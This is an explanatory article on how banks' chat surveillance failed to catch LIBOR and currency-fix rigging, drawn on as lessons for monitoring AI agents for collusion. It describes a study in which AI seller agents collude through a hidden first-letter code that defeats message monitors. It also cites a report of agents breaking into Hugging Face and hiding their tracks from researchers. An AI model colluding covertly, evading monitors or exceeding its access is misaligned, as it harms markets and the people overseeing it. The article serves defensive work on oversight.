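# What Trading-Floor Communications Surveillance Teaches About Monitoring AI Agents for Collusion

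## Benchmarks, bank surveillance and AI agents: the basics

Banks record their traders' emails, chat messages and phone calls and search them for signs of market abuse. This practice is called communications surveillance. One of its purposes is to catch collusion, in which parties who should act independently coordinate in ways that harm the people they serve or the market. Its history is partly embarrassing, because traders at large banks rigged important interest-rate and currency benchmarks for years and discussed much of it in chat rooms.

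People who run AI agents now face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps by using software tools and exchanging messages. Companies have begun to run agents in groups, which also produce long written records that someone has to check for coordination nobody asked for. How much the banks' experience helps depends partly on what the traders stood to gain.

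### Two ways of setting a benchmark

A benchmark is a published rate used to price other contracts. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was a benchmark that indicated the average interest rate large banks paid to borrow from one another in London without collateral. Derivatives, mortgages and business loans all referred to it. The FSA's *Internal Audit report* (2013), in which the UK's then financial regulator examined its own handling of LIBOR, describes how the rate was set between 2007 and 2009. A panel of banks submitted rates for ten currencies and, within each currency, fifteen borrowing periods from overnight to twelve months. The day's LIBOR for each currency and period was the average of the submissions left after dropping the highest and lowest quarters.

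The British Bankers' Association, the trade body that oversaw the process, defined a submission as the rate at which a bank "believes it could borrow funds should it wish to do so", just before 11am. A submission was therefore an opinion that did not have to be based on an actual loan, and during the financial crisis banks made so few loans at some maturities that there was little to check it against. Dropping the highest and lowest submissions gave some protection against a single extreme one. It gave less protection against a slightly distorted submission, which could stay inside the average, or against several banks distorting theirs in the same direction. Even a submission low enough to fall into the discarded quarter had an effect, because it pushed another low submission back into the average and a higher one out of it.

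The 4pm WM Reuters fix, one of the two most widely used foreign exchange benchmarks of the same years, was calculated from trades. Pension funds and asset managers used it to value their portfolios. The *Final Notice* (2015) to Barclays, a penalty decision by the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the FSA's successor, explains how banks became involved. Before 4pm, clients would order a stated amount of currency "at the fix rate", and the bank would agree to deal at that rate before it was known. The bank then had to buy the currency. If its average purchase price was below the fix rate, it kept the difference, and if the price was above, it took the loss.

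An invented example shows the temptation. Clients have ordered €100 million at the fix, and the euro stands at $1.2500. The bank first buys €60 million at that price. Around four o'clock it rapidly buys the other €40 million at an average of $1.2505, which helps lift the fix to $1.2506. The bank has paid an average of $1.2502 per euro and sells at $1.2506, for a profit of $40,000. The clients pay $60,000 more than they would have at $1.2500, and the remaining $20,000 goes to whoever sold the bank its last €40 million. If heavy selling elsewhere had pulled the fix down to $1.2499, the bank would have lost $30,000 on the same purchases.

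That last possibility is why a trader would want to know what other banks are holding. If a rival's clients are also buying, the rival gains from the same upward move and might help to produce it. If they are selling, the rival will push the rate down unless the two banks trade with each other beforehand, which dealers call netting off. The FCA does not always regard netting off as improper. A profit at the fix does not prove misconduct either, because a bank honestly covering its orders may make money or lose it, and a large purchase can move the rate whatever the buyer intends.

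### Who watches the traders

Barclays divided oversight into what banks call three lines of defence. The first was the managers of the trading business, who were responsible for the controls on their own desks. The second was compliance, risk and legal, which supported those managers. The third was internal audit, whose job was to check whether the other controls worked.

The arrangement relies heavily on people who work close enough to the trading to understand it and who also earn their living from it. Barclays relied on them too much. The FCA found that from 2008 to 2013 the bank depended mainly on the currency business to identify its own risks, that some of the managers responsible knew of the misconduct or took part in it, and that the control departments failed to challenge them effectively.

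Those departments search two kinds of record. Communications surveillance covers what staff write and say. Trade surveillance covers orders and trades, and looks for suspicious patterns such as a burst of buying around the fix. In the example above, trade data would show the minute in which the bank bought the last €40 million, but not whether the trader was covering client orders or trying to push the rate. A message might show the trader's purpose. Trade surveillance was even less useful for LIBOR because a submission is not an order. An investigator would have had to compare the bank's submissions with the derivatives positions that stood to gain from them.

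Messages can also be ambiguous. Chat rooms were common in the currency market, and the FCA did not object to the rooms themselves, but it warned that so much information passing between firms raised the risk of leaks and collusion. Many rooms were "persistent", meaning that a conversation between people at several banks could run for weeks or months, and anyone invited could scroll back through all of it.

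### What AI agents are and how they communicate

A language model takes in text and produces text. To turn it into an agent, developers put it inside a program that gives it a task and checks its output for requests in an agreed format. These requests, called tool calls, might be to search a database, run code or make a payment. The program carries out each request and adds the result to the model's next input, and the cycle repeats until the task is finished.

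A message from one agent appears as text in another agent's prompt. Agents can also share files, so one can read a note that another wrote an hour earlier without any message passing between them. Even a tool call can inform other agents if they can see its effects, such as an order placed on an exchange.

*Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening* (Denamganaï, 2026) uses a small simulated market in which three sellers and three buyers, all AI agents, trade for ten rounds called hours. Each seller may send one message an hour, which the other sellers receive at the start of the next hour, and agents keep private notes from earlier rounds. The experimenter can log the messages, the notes and the exact prompt that preceded each action, which is a more complete record than any bank has of a trader.

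Groups of agents can be much larger than this. *Quants like Andrew Ang are making the case for AI agents* describes a system by Andrew Ang, a former BlackRock executive, in which roughly 50 agents share the work of allocating a portfolio. *Why ‘AI swarms’ have some experts calling for stricter regulation* (Wright, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 about 1,200 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, dividing up the tasks and hiding their tracks from human researchers.

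### How far finance uses agents

Financial firms use AI agents widely but let them decide very little. The best figures come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a joint survey by the Bank of England and the FCA. It drew answers from 196 firms, 105 of which completed the detailed questions about agents. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 80% of those 105 had deployed agents. Some 46% had agents that could act within fixed rules, 22% had agents that needed human approval for certain actions, and only 2% had agents that could start and finish actions with little human involvement. No more than 9% used agents for sensitive work such as executing trades or initiating payments, or expected to within the coming year.

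These figures come from the firms themselves, and Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise treating adoption claims cautiously because "agent" has no clear definition. The low figures for autonomy are easier to believe because other surveys have similar findings. Lyudvig (2026), in *AI Adoption Accelerates in Capital Markets, but Autonomy Remains Limited*, reports that nearly half of the capital-markets firms in one survey had generative AI in production. InvestmentNews' *Most asset managers are using AI* reports that 55% of 131 asset managers had built AI into the investment process of at least one strategy, but most were far from giving it real autonomy.

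Several banks limit what AI agents can decide. *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* (Almazora, 2026) describes "digital employees" at BNY that have their own logins and a human manager who reviews their work. UBS's agents gather information from client meetings, accounts and emails, and can execute trades and money transfers after an adviser approves them. Morgan Stanley rules out autonomy over portfolio decisions. JPMorgan's researchers have tested eight agents that shift money between asset classes on historical data, but the bank does not let AI decide real trades. Neither do Goldman Sachs, Citadel or Bridgewater, according to a Financial Times report summarised in 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

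Banks are even more wary of other people's agents. *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* (Daly, 2026) reports that JPMorgan, Citigroup and three other large US banks have restricted or blocked outside agents' access because they find it hard to tell actions a customer has authorised from those of a rogue agent. Cryptocurrency exchanges are further along, with bots already trading there. One industry executive quoted in *Who's trading your crypto?* (Ang, 2026) expects trading through agents to be the norm by 2028.

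Traders mostly doubt that agents will replace them soon. Those in *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026) cite the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships. Bond traders at investment firms told a conference in Boston that their obligations to clients must govern how far they scale up AI (Barnes, *FILS US 2026*). Traders have an obvious interest in saying this, and some of their superiors are considering replacing them. One senior figure quoted in *AI could shrink trader roles* wondered whether to replace ten traders with eight agents, an AI engineer and a single risk manager to supervise.

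So in late 2026, collusion between banks' trading agents is largely a future risk. But agents such as those at UBS already have access to confidential information, and controls on that access are patchy. In the British survey, 94% of the firms that answered in full had a firm-wide AI policy or set of standards, but only about half reported ongoing monitoring, and about half reported testing for leaks. *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (The Star, 2025) reports that the FCA intends to apply its existing rules on senior managers' responsibility, so a bank's bosses will be accountable for what its agents do.

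### Three forms of collusion

Colluders can agree in plain words, use a private code, or coordinate without sending any messages about it. Denamganaï draws much the same distinction for AI agents. The distinction matters because each form of collusion leaves evidence in a different place.

When two sellers agree in writing to hold their prices at 95, a monitor that has the message and understands it can catch them. Most of the difficulty is practical, because somebody has to record the channel, find the message among many others and recognise it as a price-fixing agreement.

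A private code is a convention known only to sender and receiver that gives an ordinary-looking message a second meaning. In one version of Denamganaï's market, the first letter of a seller's message told its partner whether to hold or lower its price, while everyone else saw a remark about trading conditions. If the code is good enough, the messages follow the same statistical pattern as innocent ones, and a monitor that reads only messages can do no better than guess. Evidence then has to come from elsewhere, such as how the partner behaves after receiving a message.

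Tacit collusion needs no messages. Each party watches and responds to what the others do, and prices settle at levels they would not reach under competition. 凤凰网 mentions a Wharton School simulation in which AI programs traded with one another and could drift into manipulating prices by repeatedly responding to each other's moves, without communicating. Denamganaï's market includes a related case, in which two sellers share a bonus on their combined profit and their messages stay neutral. In both cases, there are no incriminating messages for communications surveillance to find. Forms of collusion can also mix in practice, since two parties may agree openly once, on an unrecorded channel, and then rely on a code or on habit.

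### How to describe a monitor's mistakes

Surveillance systems produce alerts: messages, conversations or trades flagged for a person to review. Five measures describe how good the alerts are.

- *Recall* is the share of real cases that the monitor flags.
- The *base rate* is how common real cases are among everything the monitor examines.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of innocent items that the monitor flags.
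- The *false-alert share* is the share of alerts that prove innocent on review.
- *AUROC* is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen real case a higher score than a randomly chosen innocent one, so that 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is a perfect ranking.

The phrase "false positive rate" often causes confusion here because banks usually use it for the false-alert share (the fraction of alerts that are false), while statisticians use it for the false-alarm rate (the fraction of all innocent items that are flagged). The same system can score very badly on the first and very well on the second.

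## How traders rigged benchmarks in chat rooms and how they were caught

### Asking for a different LIBOR

Derivatives traders at Barclays tried to move LIBOR by asking the bank's submitters, who sent in its rates each morning, for higher or lower figures. The submitters worked on the desk that managed the bank's short-term borrowing, while the traders worked on other desks and held contracts whose payments rose or fell with the published rate. In June 2012 the FSA fined the bank and published a notice quoting many of their emails and instant messages, most of which are easy to understand. "We need a really low 3m fix," one trader wrote on a Friday in March 2006, meaning the three-month rate. On the Monday the submitter answered, "I am going 90 altho 91 is what I should be posting". A request the following month got the reply "Done…for you big boy".

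The FSA counted at least 173 requests about dollar LIBOR between 2005 and 2009, 58 about EURIBOR (the equivalent rate for the euro) and 26 about yen LIBOR. A message asking for a high one-month rate and a low three-month rate counted as two requests, so there were fewer messages than requests. Still, the practice was routine, and dollar traders made requests on 16 of the 20 submission days in February 2006. One trader put reminders to ask in his calendar, and another would shout across the desk to check that no colleague wanted the opposite.

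Traders could profit from very small distortions. Sixteen banks submitted dollar rates, and the benchmark was the average of the middle eight. If a bank shifted its submission by one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) and stayed among those eight, the average moved by an eighth of a basis point. One Barclays trading desk had about $80 billion of contracts resetting on a single day in March 2006. One basis point of interest on that sum for three months is about $2 million, so an eighth of a basis point was worth about $250,000.

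The traders' requests did not always work, and it is hard to show when they did. The FSA compared 111 of the dollar requests with the bank's submissions on that day and the day before, and with its position among the other banks. About 70% of the submissions fitted the request, 14% did not, and the rest were unclear. For 42 EURIBOR requests, 86% did. These percentages prove little alone, because a submission can fit a request by chance and the FSA published no comparison with days when nobody had asked. The submitters' replies are better evidence. One submitter admitted moving rates by a basis point or two to oblige the traders, but thought Barclays could have borrowed at those rates. Another denied taking the requests into account.

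Most of this manipulation was by one bank acting alone. But Barclays traders also made at least 63 requests to traders at other banks, nearly all about EURIBOR. The most elaborate scheme was to lower three-month EURIBOR on 19 March 2007, when it would settle a large batch of futures contracts. By the previous December, a Barclays trader was planning to build up contracts that would gain from a low rate. He then asked traders at several other banks to get their banks' submissions lowered. "If you breathe a word of this I'm not telling you anything else," he told one of them by instant message. He wanted to hide the plan from the market but seems not to have worried that his employer might read the message.

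At RBS the favours sometimes cost money. The FSA found that between September 2008 and August 2009 one RBS trader made corrupt payments of at least £199,000 to two brokers, firms that arrange deals between banks, to increase his influence over them. The bank also made at least 23 wash trades, which cancel each other out and serve only to generate commission. Wash trades leave an unusual pattern in the trading records, which friendly requests do not.

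From September 2007 Barclays' submitters also lowered their rates on managers' instructions. A bank that reported high borrowing costs looked weak, and Bloomberg had asked in print what was wrong at Barclays, whose submissions were the highest on several panels. Senior managers disliked the publicity, and managers below them told the submitters to keep closer to the other banks. On 29 November 2007, for example, a submitter planned to enter 5.50% for one-month dollars, but Barclays entered 5.30% after a conference call. The FSA calls this lowballing. It did not require any agreement between banks, because each bank's submissions were public and a submitter could stay near the others without speaking to them.

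### Preparing for the four o'clock fix

A submitter could change LIBOR by typing a different number, but to change the 4pm currency fix, traders had to buy or sell enough to move the market around the time it was set. WM Reuters took its prices from the minute between 3:59:30 and 4:00:30. Small groups of traders at different banks prepared by telling each other about their clients' orders in chat rooms, sometimes using code words for the clients. The FCA's 2014 notice on RBS describes these groups as tight-knit and careful about whom they admitted. One group called itself "a co-operative", or was called that by others.

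Suppose four traders in a chat room want the pound to fall against the dollar at the four o'clock fix. Three of them have clients selling pounds at the fix, so their banks gain if the fix is below the price at which the banks sell those pounds in the market.

The fourth trader's clients want to buy pounds. He could net his order off against a seller in the chat room, but that would leave the group with less to sell. Instead, he finds a seller outside the room, which traders called "leaving you with the ammo".

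The three sellers can also find an outsider who plans to buy pounds at the fix and net off part of their order against that purchase. The group then has less to sell, but it has also removed a buyer who would have pushed the rate the other way. Traders called this "clearing the decks" or "taking out the filth". The sellers can also pass all their orders to one member ("giving you the ammo"), who can time the selling better than three people acting separately.

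"Building" meant taking on extra orders from outside the group. A trader might agree to buy pounds from another bank at the fix rate. He could then sell more pounds before the fix and would gain more if the rate fell. "Overselling", or "overbuying" when the group wanted the rate to rise, meant trading more at the fix than the bank needed to cover its net orders.

Netting off changes who controls the remaining trading, but not the gap between total buying and total selling. That makes several of these manoeuvres hard to tell from ordinary risk management. Building and overselling are harder to excuse because they add to the bank's risk.

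### Thirty-eight minutes at RBS

The FCA's example from RBS takes place on an unspecified day and involves traders at three other banks, which the FCA calls Firms A, B and C. All amounts are in pounds to be exchanged for dollars.

| Time | In the chat room | In the market |
|---|---|---|
| 3:22pm | Firm A has about £200m to sell at the fix | RBS starts building after this message |
| 3:45pm | Another office of Firm A has £100m to sell; RBS has £80m | |
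| 3:46pm | Firm B has about £60m to sell | |
| 3:48pm | Firm C has the same amount to buy and agrees to net it off with Firm B | |
| 3:50:30 to 3:52:10pm | RBS now has more than £200m to sell | RBS sells £93m; the rate falls from 1.6276 to 1.6250 |
| 3:54pm | Firm A has netted off part of its order with two outsiders and has about £140m left | RBS sells another £74m by 3:59:30; the rate reaches 1.6233 |
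| 3:59:30 to 4:00:30pm | | RBS sells £182m; the rate falls to 1.6213 |

RBS made more than 32% of all sterling-dollar sales on the Reuters trading platform in the sixty seconds of the fix, and RBS and Firm A together made 41%. WM Reuters then published a fix of 1.6218, and RBS's profit was $615,000.

The most incriminating number is the amount RBS had to sell, which it built up to £399 million although its clients' orders came to a net £202 million. Almost half of its selling therefore had nothing to do with covering client orders. The messages show why RBS nearly doubled its exposure a few minutes before the fix. It knew that Firm A would be selling too, and that Firm B's and Firm C's orders had cancelled out.

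About two-thirds of the fall came in the nine minutes before the window opened. RBS was selling early, at better prices, because it expected the fix to be lower. If the $615,000 covers the whole £399 million, the bank sold its pounds at an average of about 1.6233 and bought them at 1.6218. A check limited to the sixty seconds of the fix would have missed nearly half of what RBS sold on the platform.

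How much the clients lost is uncertain. RBS's clients lost a combined $202,000 for every tenth of a cent that the fix fell, but the pound might have fallen anyway, because Firm A and RBS both had large genuine orders to sell. The FCA described the episode as an attempt at manipulation and did not estimate what the fix would otherwise have been.

To rig the benchmark, RBS needed to influence only one pair of currencies for about ten minutes, and it did so by selling £349 million on one platform. Euromoney's *Spot trading ethics questioned in WMR probe* relayed the doubts of some people in the market, who thought no individual trader could command enough money to move prices in so large a market. They were probably right about the currency market as a whole over a day.

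The FCA's later example from Barclays is similar. Traders at five banks began comparing their orders at 10:06am. Barclays had $306 million to buy, increased this to $505 million, encouraged Firm B to take another $135 million from a broker, and made $286,000. At 3:51pm a trader at Firm D had dollars to sell. Barclays used the "ammo" manoeuvre to keep its own order whole, offering to match with Firm D only if no broker would take the dollars. A minute later Firm D's orders had changed and it was buying as well.

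Not every scheme made money. Clients can leave a stop-loss order, which tells the bank to deal once the rate reaches a certain level. One Barclays client left an order to buy £77 million, and a trader spent about an hour trying to push the pound up far enough to trigger it, describing the attempts to traders at three other banks in a chat room. The third attempt succeeded with a purchase of £1 million, the only trade on the platform at that price at the time. Barclays lost the equivalent of $63,845 on the episode. A search for unusually profitable trading would have missed the scheme, but the chat room held a full record of it.

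### How LIBOR manipulation came to light

The first public doubts about LIBOR were about lowballing, where banks submitted rates that were too low, and not about favours for traders. On 16 April 2008 the Wall Street Journal reported that bankers distrusted the rate. The next day a Barclays manager told the FSA in a routine call that LIBOR submissions had been too low and that Barclays was, to some extent, "part of the pack". The British Bankers' Association opened a consultation in June. In August it announced that every contributing bank was confident in its submissions, and it kept the existing process. Barclays had contributed to the consultation without mentioning its own conduct, and it continued lowballing afterwards.

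Statistics raised suspicion but could not show whether banks were lying. LIBOR had drifted away from other measures of borrowing costs. Banks might have been submitting false rates, or the crisis might have left so few loans between banks that honest submissions no longer meant much. The FSA's internal auditors later noted that a Bank for International Settlements article in March 2008 and an International Monetary Fund report that October both recognised the disruption, but neither concluded that banks were understating their rates.

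The formal inquiry started in the United States. Financial Advisor, a trade magazine, reported in May 2013 that the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US derivatives regulator, had asked the FSA for help in 2008. By May 2009 the CFTC had sent information requests to certain firms. The FSA began looking into manipulation in 2009 and opened a formal investigation in early 2010. The emails and instant messages that investigators collected were critical to the cases against Barclays, UBS and RBS.

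These messages probably revealed an offence that the regulators had not suspected. The FSA's auditors reviewed about 97,000 FSA documents from January 2007 to May 2009 that contained the letters "IBOR". They found 74 sets of communications that mentioned lowballing or could have hinted at it, but no references to manipulation by traders. Some records were missing, and the search would not have caught messages that used another name for the rate. But if the FSA had heard nothing about the traders, then investigators examining lowballing found the traders' requests only when they could read the banks' archives.

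### What set off the foreign exchange inquiry

The currency scandal has a less certain beginning. In June 2013 five dealers told Bloomberg that traders had been rigging the WM Reuters rates. Treasury & Risk reprinted the report as *Traders Said to Rig Currency Rates* (2013). Two of the dealers said the rigging had gone on for at least a decade, and that dealers colluded with people at other firms to improve their chances. An FCA spokesman said the regulator knew of the allegations and was speaking to the relevant parties. According to The Irish Times' *Traders accused of manipulating foreign exchange rates*, the regulator was still only considering an inquiry.

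The FCA's formal investigation began about four months later. When the FCA announced its first fines on 12 November 2014, it said the investigation had lasted 13 months, which puts the start around October 2013. A US inquiry was public by mid-November 2013, when a New York Times story described a group of traders nicknamed "the cartel" (excerpted in Better Markets' *U.S. Investigates Currency Trades by Major Banks*, 2013).

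Newspapers may have prompted the investigations, but there were rumours the year before that regulators were already interested. *Bank of England Foreign Exchange Market Investigation*, by the barrister Lord Grabiner, transcribes a call from November 2012 in which a market commentator passed on talk that regulators were looking at the fix "very closely". Nobody on the call knew whether this was true, and in April 2013 a bank salesman was still saying he could not believe that regulators had not looked yet.

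The other complication is that banks reported themselves. The FCA credited RBS and Barclays with promptly bringing the conduct to its attention, but gave no dates. Euromoney's market sources also said several banks had handed over traders' messages. The known dates best fit a sequence in which dealers talked to journalists, banks searched their own chat rooms and reported what they found, and the FCA then opened its investigation. But the FCA's notices on the two banks and its announcement of the fines do not explain what prompted the investigation, and some banks may have come forward before the press reported the conduct.

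In the accounts of both scandals, dealers, journalists and regulators raised the suspicions, and the recorded messages then provided the proof. None of these accounts credits a bank's routine surveillance with detecting the rigging.

### The fines

The British penalties for the two scandals were as follows. The LIBOR figures come from the FSA's *Annual Report 2012/13*.

| Bank | LIBOR fine (FSA) | Foreign exchange fine (FCA) |
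|---|---|---|
| Barclays | £59.5m, June 2012 | £284.4m, May 2015 |
| UBS | £160m, December 2012 | £233.8m, November 2014 |
| RBS | £87.5m, February 2013 | £217.0m, November 2014 |
| Citibank | – | £225.6m, November 2014 |
| JPMorgan Chase | – | £222.2m, November 2014 |
| HSBC | – | £216.4m, November 2014 |

American authorities often imposed larger penalties. In the LIBOR case, the CFTC (2012) fined Barclays $200 million, and the bank agreed to pay the US Justice Department another $160 million. In November 2014 the CFTC fined the five currency banks more than $1.4 billion in total. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency fined Citibank and JPMorgan $350 million each, and the Swiss regulator recovered 134 million francs from UBS. By then, Britain's Serious Fraud Office was investigating individuals.

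The British FCA's formal reason for fining the banks over currency trading was that they had failed to organise and supervise their businesses properly. The regulator increased the November 2014 fines because the industry had not learned from LIBOR.

### What the banks' own monitoring did

For most of the time that Barclays traders were asking for favourable LIBOR submissions, nobody at the bank was checking for these requests. Barclays did not consider LIBOR submissions a significant risk, and the FSA found that the bank had no controls specific to them until December 2009. Barclays started looking for anomalous submissions in April 2010 and comparing submissions with actual loans that May. The FSA also asked three managers with some responsibility for the submitters' desk who was in charge of its controls. Each gave a different answer, and none accepted that the job was theirs.

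Currency traders' messages received little more attention. According to the FCA, Barclays had no automated monitoring of communications in its London foreign exchange business before February 2013, although it did some limited checking. It then introduced automated monitoring of chat rooms but still missed the main kinds of misconduct. In a risk assessment that year, the bank noted that three of its currency businesses had no formal surveillance, and it proposed finding a budget as the remedy for one of them.

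RBS began earlier, in January 2010, with what the FCA called "very limited monitoring of chat rooms", which failed to pick up either the leaks of client information or the collusion. The bank piloted a better system in December 2012 and February 2013, but did not roll it out fully until after the period the FCA investigated, which ended in October 2013. In the meantime it restricted chats with other banks, but allowed exceptions that some traders exploited. Both banks also monitored trades, but neither had designed that monitoring to catch such leaks or collusion.

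These findings are weaker evidence against communications surveillance than they first appear. For years, Barclays had no automated search for its currency traders to evade. The real tests are RBS from 2010 and Barclays from February 2013, when some monitoring was running and missed the conduct. The FCA did not publish what either bank's system was looking for. The scandals are therefore good evidence of the harm from not reading messages, but they provide little evidence of how many cases a competent search would have caught. That distinction matters when using them to predict how well monitors will work on AI agents.

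The plain language of the LIBOR requests suggests that even a crude search might have found some of them. But someone would first have had to decide that a derivatives trader writing to a submitter about tomorrow's rate was a problem. The people involved at Barclays treated it as normal. It was May 2009 before a submitter turned down a euro trader's request, saying that compliance would object.

### Warnings that went nowhere

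Besides using software, banks could act on concerns that people raised. Barclays' compliance department had three chances to act on LIBOR. In September 2007 a senior manager pointed out that submitters should not know the derivatives traders' positions. Compliance considered putting a barrier between the two groups, decided against it, and did not question the submitters. In December a submitter complained in an email that Barclays and other banks were contributing "patently false rates". Without speaking to the submitter, compliance told the FSA that the bank's submissions were within a reasonable range. The third chance came in late 2008, when the department heard concerns about instructions to submit low rates.

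Two clients complained to RBS, in October 2010 and January 2012, that somebody had disclosed information about client orders. In November 2011, a trader questioned whether it was right to share such information with other banks or with clients. The FCA thought these incidents should have shown RBS the risk it was running.

Barclays received a similar complaint in March 2012. A client reported that a salesperson had leaked information that outsiders could use to identify a particular client's trades, and one of the bank's traders had posted the same information in a chat room with other banks. Barclays investigated, issued new guidance and told traders to leave the shared rooms, but it did not discover how much confidential information the rooms contained.

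The LIBOR fine of June 2012 was a warning to every bank. RBS responded with a wide review of other benchmarks, starting with those that, like LIBOR, relied on submitted rates. It didn't reach benchmarks based on actual trades, such as the currency fix, until mid-2013, around the time the dealers' story appeared in the press.

The Bank of England had the longest-standing warning. Its chief foreign exchange dealer, Martin Mallett, chaired a committee of chief dealers from the large banks. The Bank appointed Grabiner to find out what its officials had known, and he concluded that Mallett knew from at least 16 May 2008 that traders were discussing their fix orders in chat rooms to net them off. Mallett told the committee that day that this looked bad and that the regulator might take an interest.

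Mallett got another hint in October 2011, when a trader told him by phone that some banks were trying to "bully the fix". In March 2012 a UBS dealer described three banks comparing orders in a chat room and finding that they were all on the same side. Mallett replied that regulators would be uncomfortable if they knew. He put the subject on the committee's agenda for April, and the discussion revealed that some banks prohibited such conversations while others had no rules about them. He left the decision to each bank. By November he was talking about the "fine line" between chattiness and collusive behaviour, but he never raised the concern with an appropriate person at the Bank or with the FSA.

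Mallett argued that the Bank had no formal policy on reporting concerns until August 2012, and that he did not know of any actual misconduct. Grabiner agreed that Mallett did not know of specific cases, and found no bad faith. Netting off could also be proper. But he considered Mallett's failure to report his concerns an error of judgement, because collecting and passing on information about the market was a large part of his job.

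The rigging was harder to recognize at the time than in hindsight because people saw only part of it. Mallett knew that traders were exchanging information about orders, but he had not seen how they used it in the minutes before four o'clock. The clients who complained to RBS and Barclays knew about leaks but probably nothing about the fix. The FSA's auditors found a similar problem in the 74 sets of communications about LIBOR, many of which were ambiguous on their own. They concluded that staff should have paid more attention to the accumulating messages and passed them to people who could consider them together.

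## Recording every channel

Investigators could prove the rigging years later because the banks had kept their traders' messages. If the traders had used their own phones, the banks would never have archived much of that evidence. Regulators therefore require firms to record business conversations and expect firms to keep those conversations on channels they can record.

### What firms must keep

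In the United States, Rule 17a-4 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires broker-dealers, firms that trade securities for clients or for themselves, to keep all communications relating to their "business as such". Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* points out that the phrase has been in the rule since 1961 and the SEC has never defined it. The rule covers messages based on their subject, whatever the device, so a text about a client's order counts even if a banker sent it from a personal phone. Broker-dealers must keep their records for three years, and investment advisers, under a separate rule, for five. These rules mostly concern written messages. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) separately requires dealers in swaps, a common type of derivative, to record phone calls that lead to a deal.

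British rules cover phone calls and electronic messages together. Under SYSC 10A, a chapter of the FCA's handbook, firms that arrange or carry out deals must record and monitor the relevant conversations, including those leading up to a deal. They must also take reasonable steps to stop employees from using unrecorded channels. The rules don't cover messages about the time and place of a meeting. A-Team Insight's *FCA Off-Channel Comms Survey Reveals 41% Senior-Level Incidents* adds that firms must record any app staff use for covered work on equipment the firm permits. Britain's rules derive from the EU's MiFID II directive, which similarly requires firms to record calls and messages intended to lead to a trade, even if no trade follows, and to keep them for five years, or up to seven if a regulator asks.

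The FCA has left its rules unchanged, and in its *Multi-firm review into off-channel communications* (2025) it declined to write new ones for particular encrypted apps. US rules may become looser. SIFMA, the main trade body for US securities firms, asks the SEC in its *Proposal for Modernizing Communications Retention Rules* (2025) to narrow the range of messages firms must keep and set a single three-year retention period. The SEC's 2026 agenda includes what it labels "deregulatory" changes to the rules for both broker-dealers and advisers. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the agency scheduled both proposals for October, and that one would clarify or remove the "business as such" test.

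Keeping messages for five years rather than three can decide whether evidence survives until an investigation. The Barclays trader who wanted a "really low" three-month LIBOR wrote that message in March 2006, and the FSA opened its formal investigation in early 2010. A bank that deleted messages after three years would have lost this one in March 2009, about a year before the investigation opened, while a bank that kept them for five would have had it until March 2011.

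### What happened when banks closed the chat rooms

On 20 August 2012, RBS banned its currency traders from permanent chats with other banks and gave them more guidance on what they could write elsewhere. The FCA found that the number of chat rooms with London traders fell materially afterwards, but that some traders exploited exceptions to the ban, which the regulator did not specify.

Barclays took its traders out of chat rooms shared with other banks one desk at a time. Managers gave oral instructions around August 2012, and a number of traders in the major currencies stopped using the rooms. Those traders received written instructions in October, seven months after the client's complaint about a leak. According to the FCA, London staff had no training on exchanging information with competitors until June 2013, and the emerging-markets desk received no written instruction to leave the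 rooms until July, nine months after the major-currency traders.

Even complete archives can be hard to use, because traders spread a single scheme over several conversations, and a reviewer who opens only one sees only part of the plan. On the day RBS sold £349 million around the fix, its trader also told a second chat room, with three more banks, that RBS had a lot of pounds to deal at the fix. In the Barclays example, the bank's trader had discussed the order by early afternoon in a room with Firms A and B, a private chat with Firm C and another room that included Firm D.

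Banks now look for signs that staff are moving a conversation elsewhere. The FCA's 2025 review calls this "channel hopping", and some of the eleven wholesale banks it surveyed had added related terms to the word lists that trigger alerts. Two banks also checked for people who used the approved apps much less than their peers did. Most of the eleven gave client-facing staff company phones, in some cases brightly coloured ones that are easy to spot on a trading floor.

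A channel that a bank believes it is recording may also have gaps. Some banks told the FCA about outages at the suppliers that record their messages, late or missing data, and difficulty confirming that they had captured everything. One transcription service was largely inaccurate. In the *Theta Lake survey* (English, 2025) of 500 compliance and IT leaders at financial firms, 82% said their firms used four or more communication platforms, and 62% said their firms had trouble reconstructing conversations that crossed between tools. Theta Lake sells software for this problem, so it has an interest in high numbers, but the FCA heard similar complaints from banks.

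### What the off-channel fines can show

In December 2021 the SEC and the CFTC began fining firms whose staff discussed business on unrecorded channels, such as personal text messages. Compliance Week's *SEC, CFTC off-channel communications penalties* puts the two agencies' combined total at nearly $3.6 billion. The SEC accounted for $2.3 billion of that, from 95 actions since its 2022 fiscal year, according to its statement in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026).

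The campaign divided the SEC. Two commissioners dissented from a case in September 2024 because they doubted that firms had "an achievable path to compliance", as Milbank's *Litigated Off-Channel Communications Charge Survives Motion to Dismiss* (2026) recounts. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the agency, also criticised the campaign. AltsWire's *SIFMA Urges SEC to Modernize Off-Channel Communications Rules* reports that enforcement has slowed considerably since the SEC's leadership changed, though a court has refused to dismiss at least one contested charge.

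These totals are a poor guide to how much collusion took place off the record. The offence is failing to keep the message, so the SEC can win a case without showing that anyone wrote anything improper. A banker who texts a client about a delayed trade breaks the rule just as a trader who texts a rival about the fix does. The SEC now says that no direct investor harm was identified in these cases and some others from the same period. That statement is also a poor guide, because the charges did not depend on finding harm and the agency's present leaders had opposed the campaign.

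The British figures have different weaknesses. The FCA asked its eleven banks for twelve months of breaches of their own policies. Three banks reported none. The other eight reported 178, and three of those eight accounted for 131. Staff at director level or above were involved in 41% of the breaches. HSF Kramer's *Has off-channel gone off the boil?* notes that vice-presidents had the most breaches, with 32, and interns and apprentices the fewest, with two, but the mix of grades varies from bank to bank, so it is hard to say which grade behaves worst. A breach of a bank's policy is also not necessarily a breach of FCA rules.

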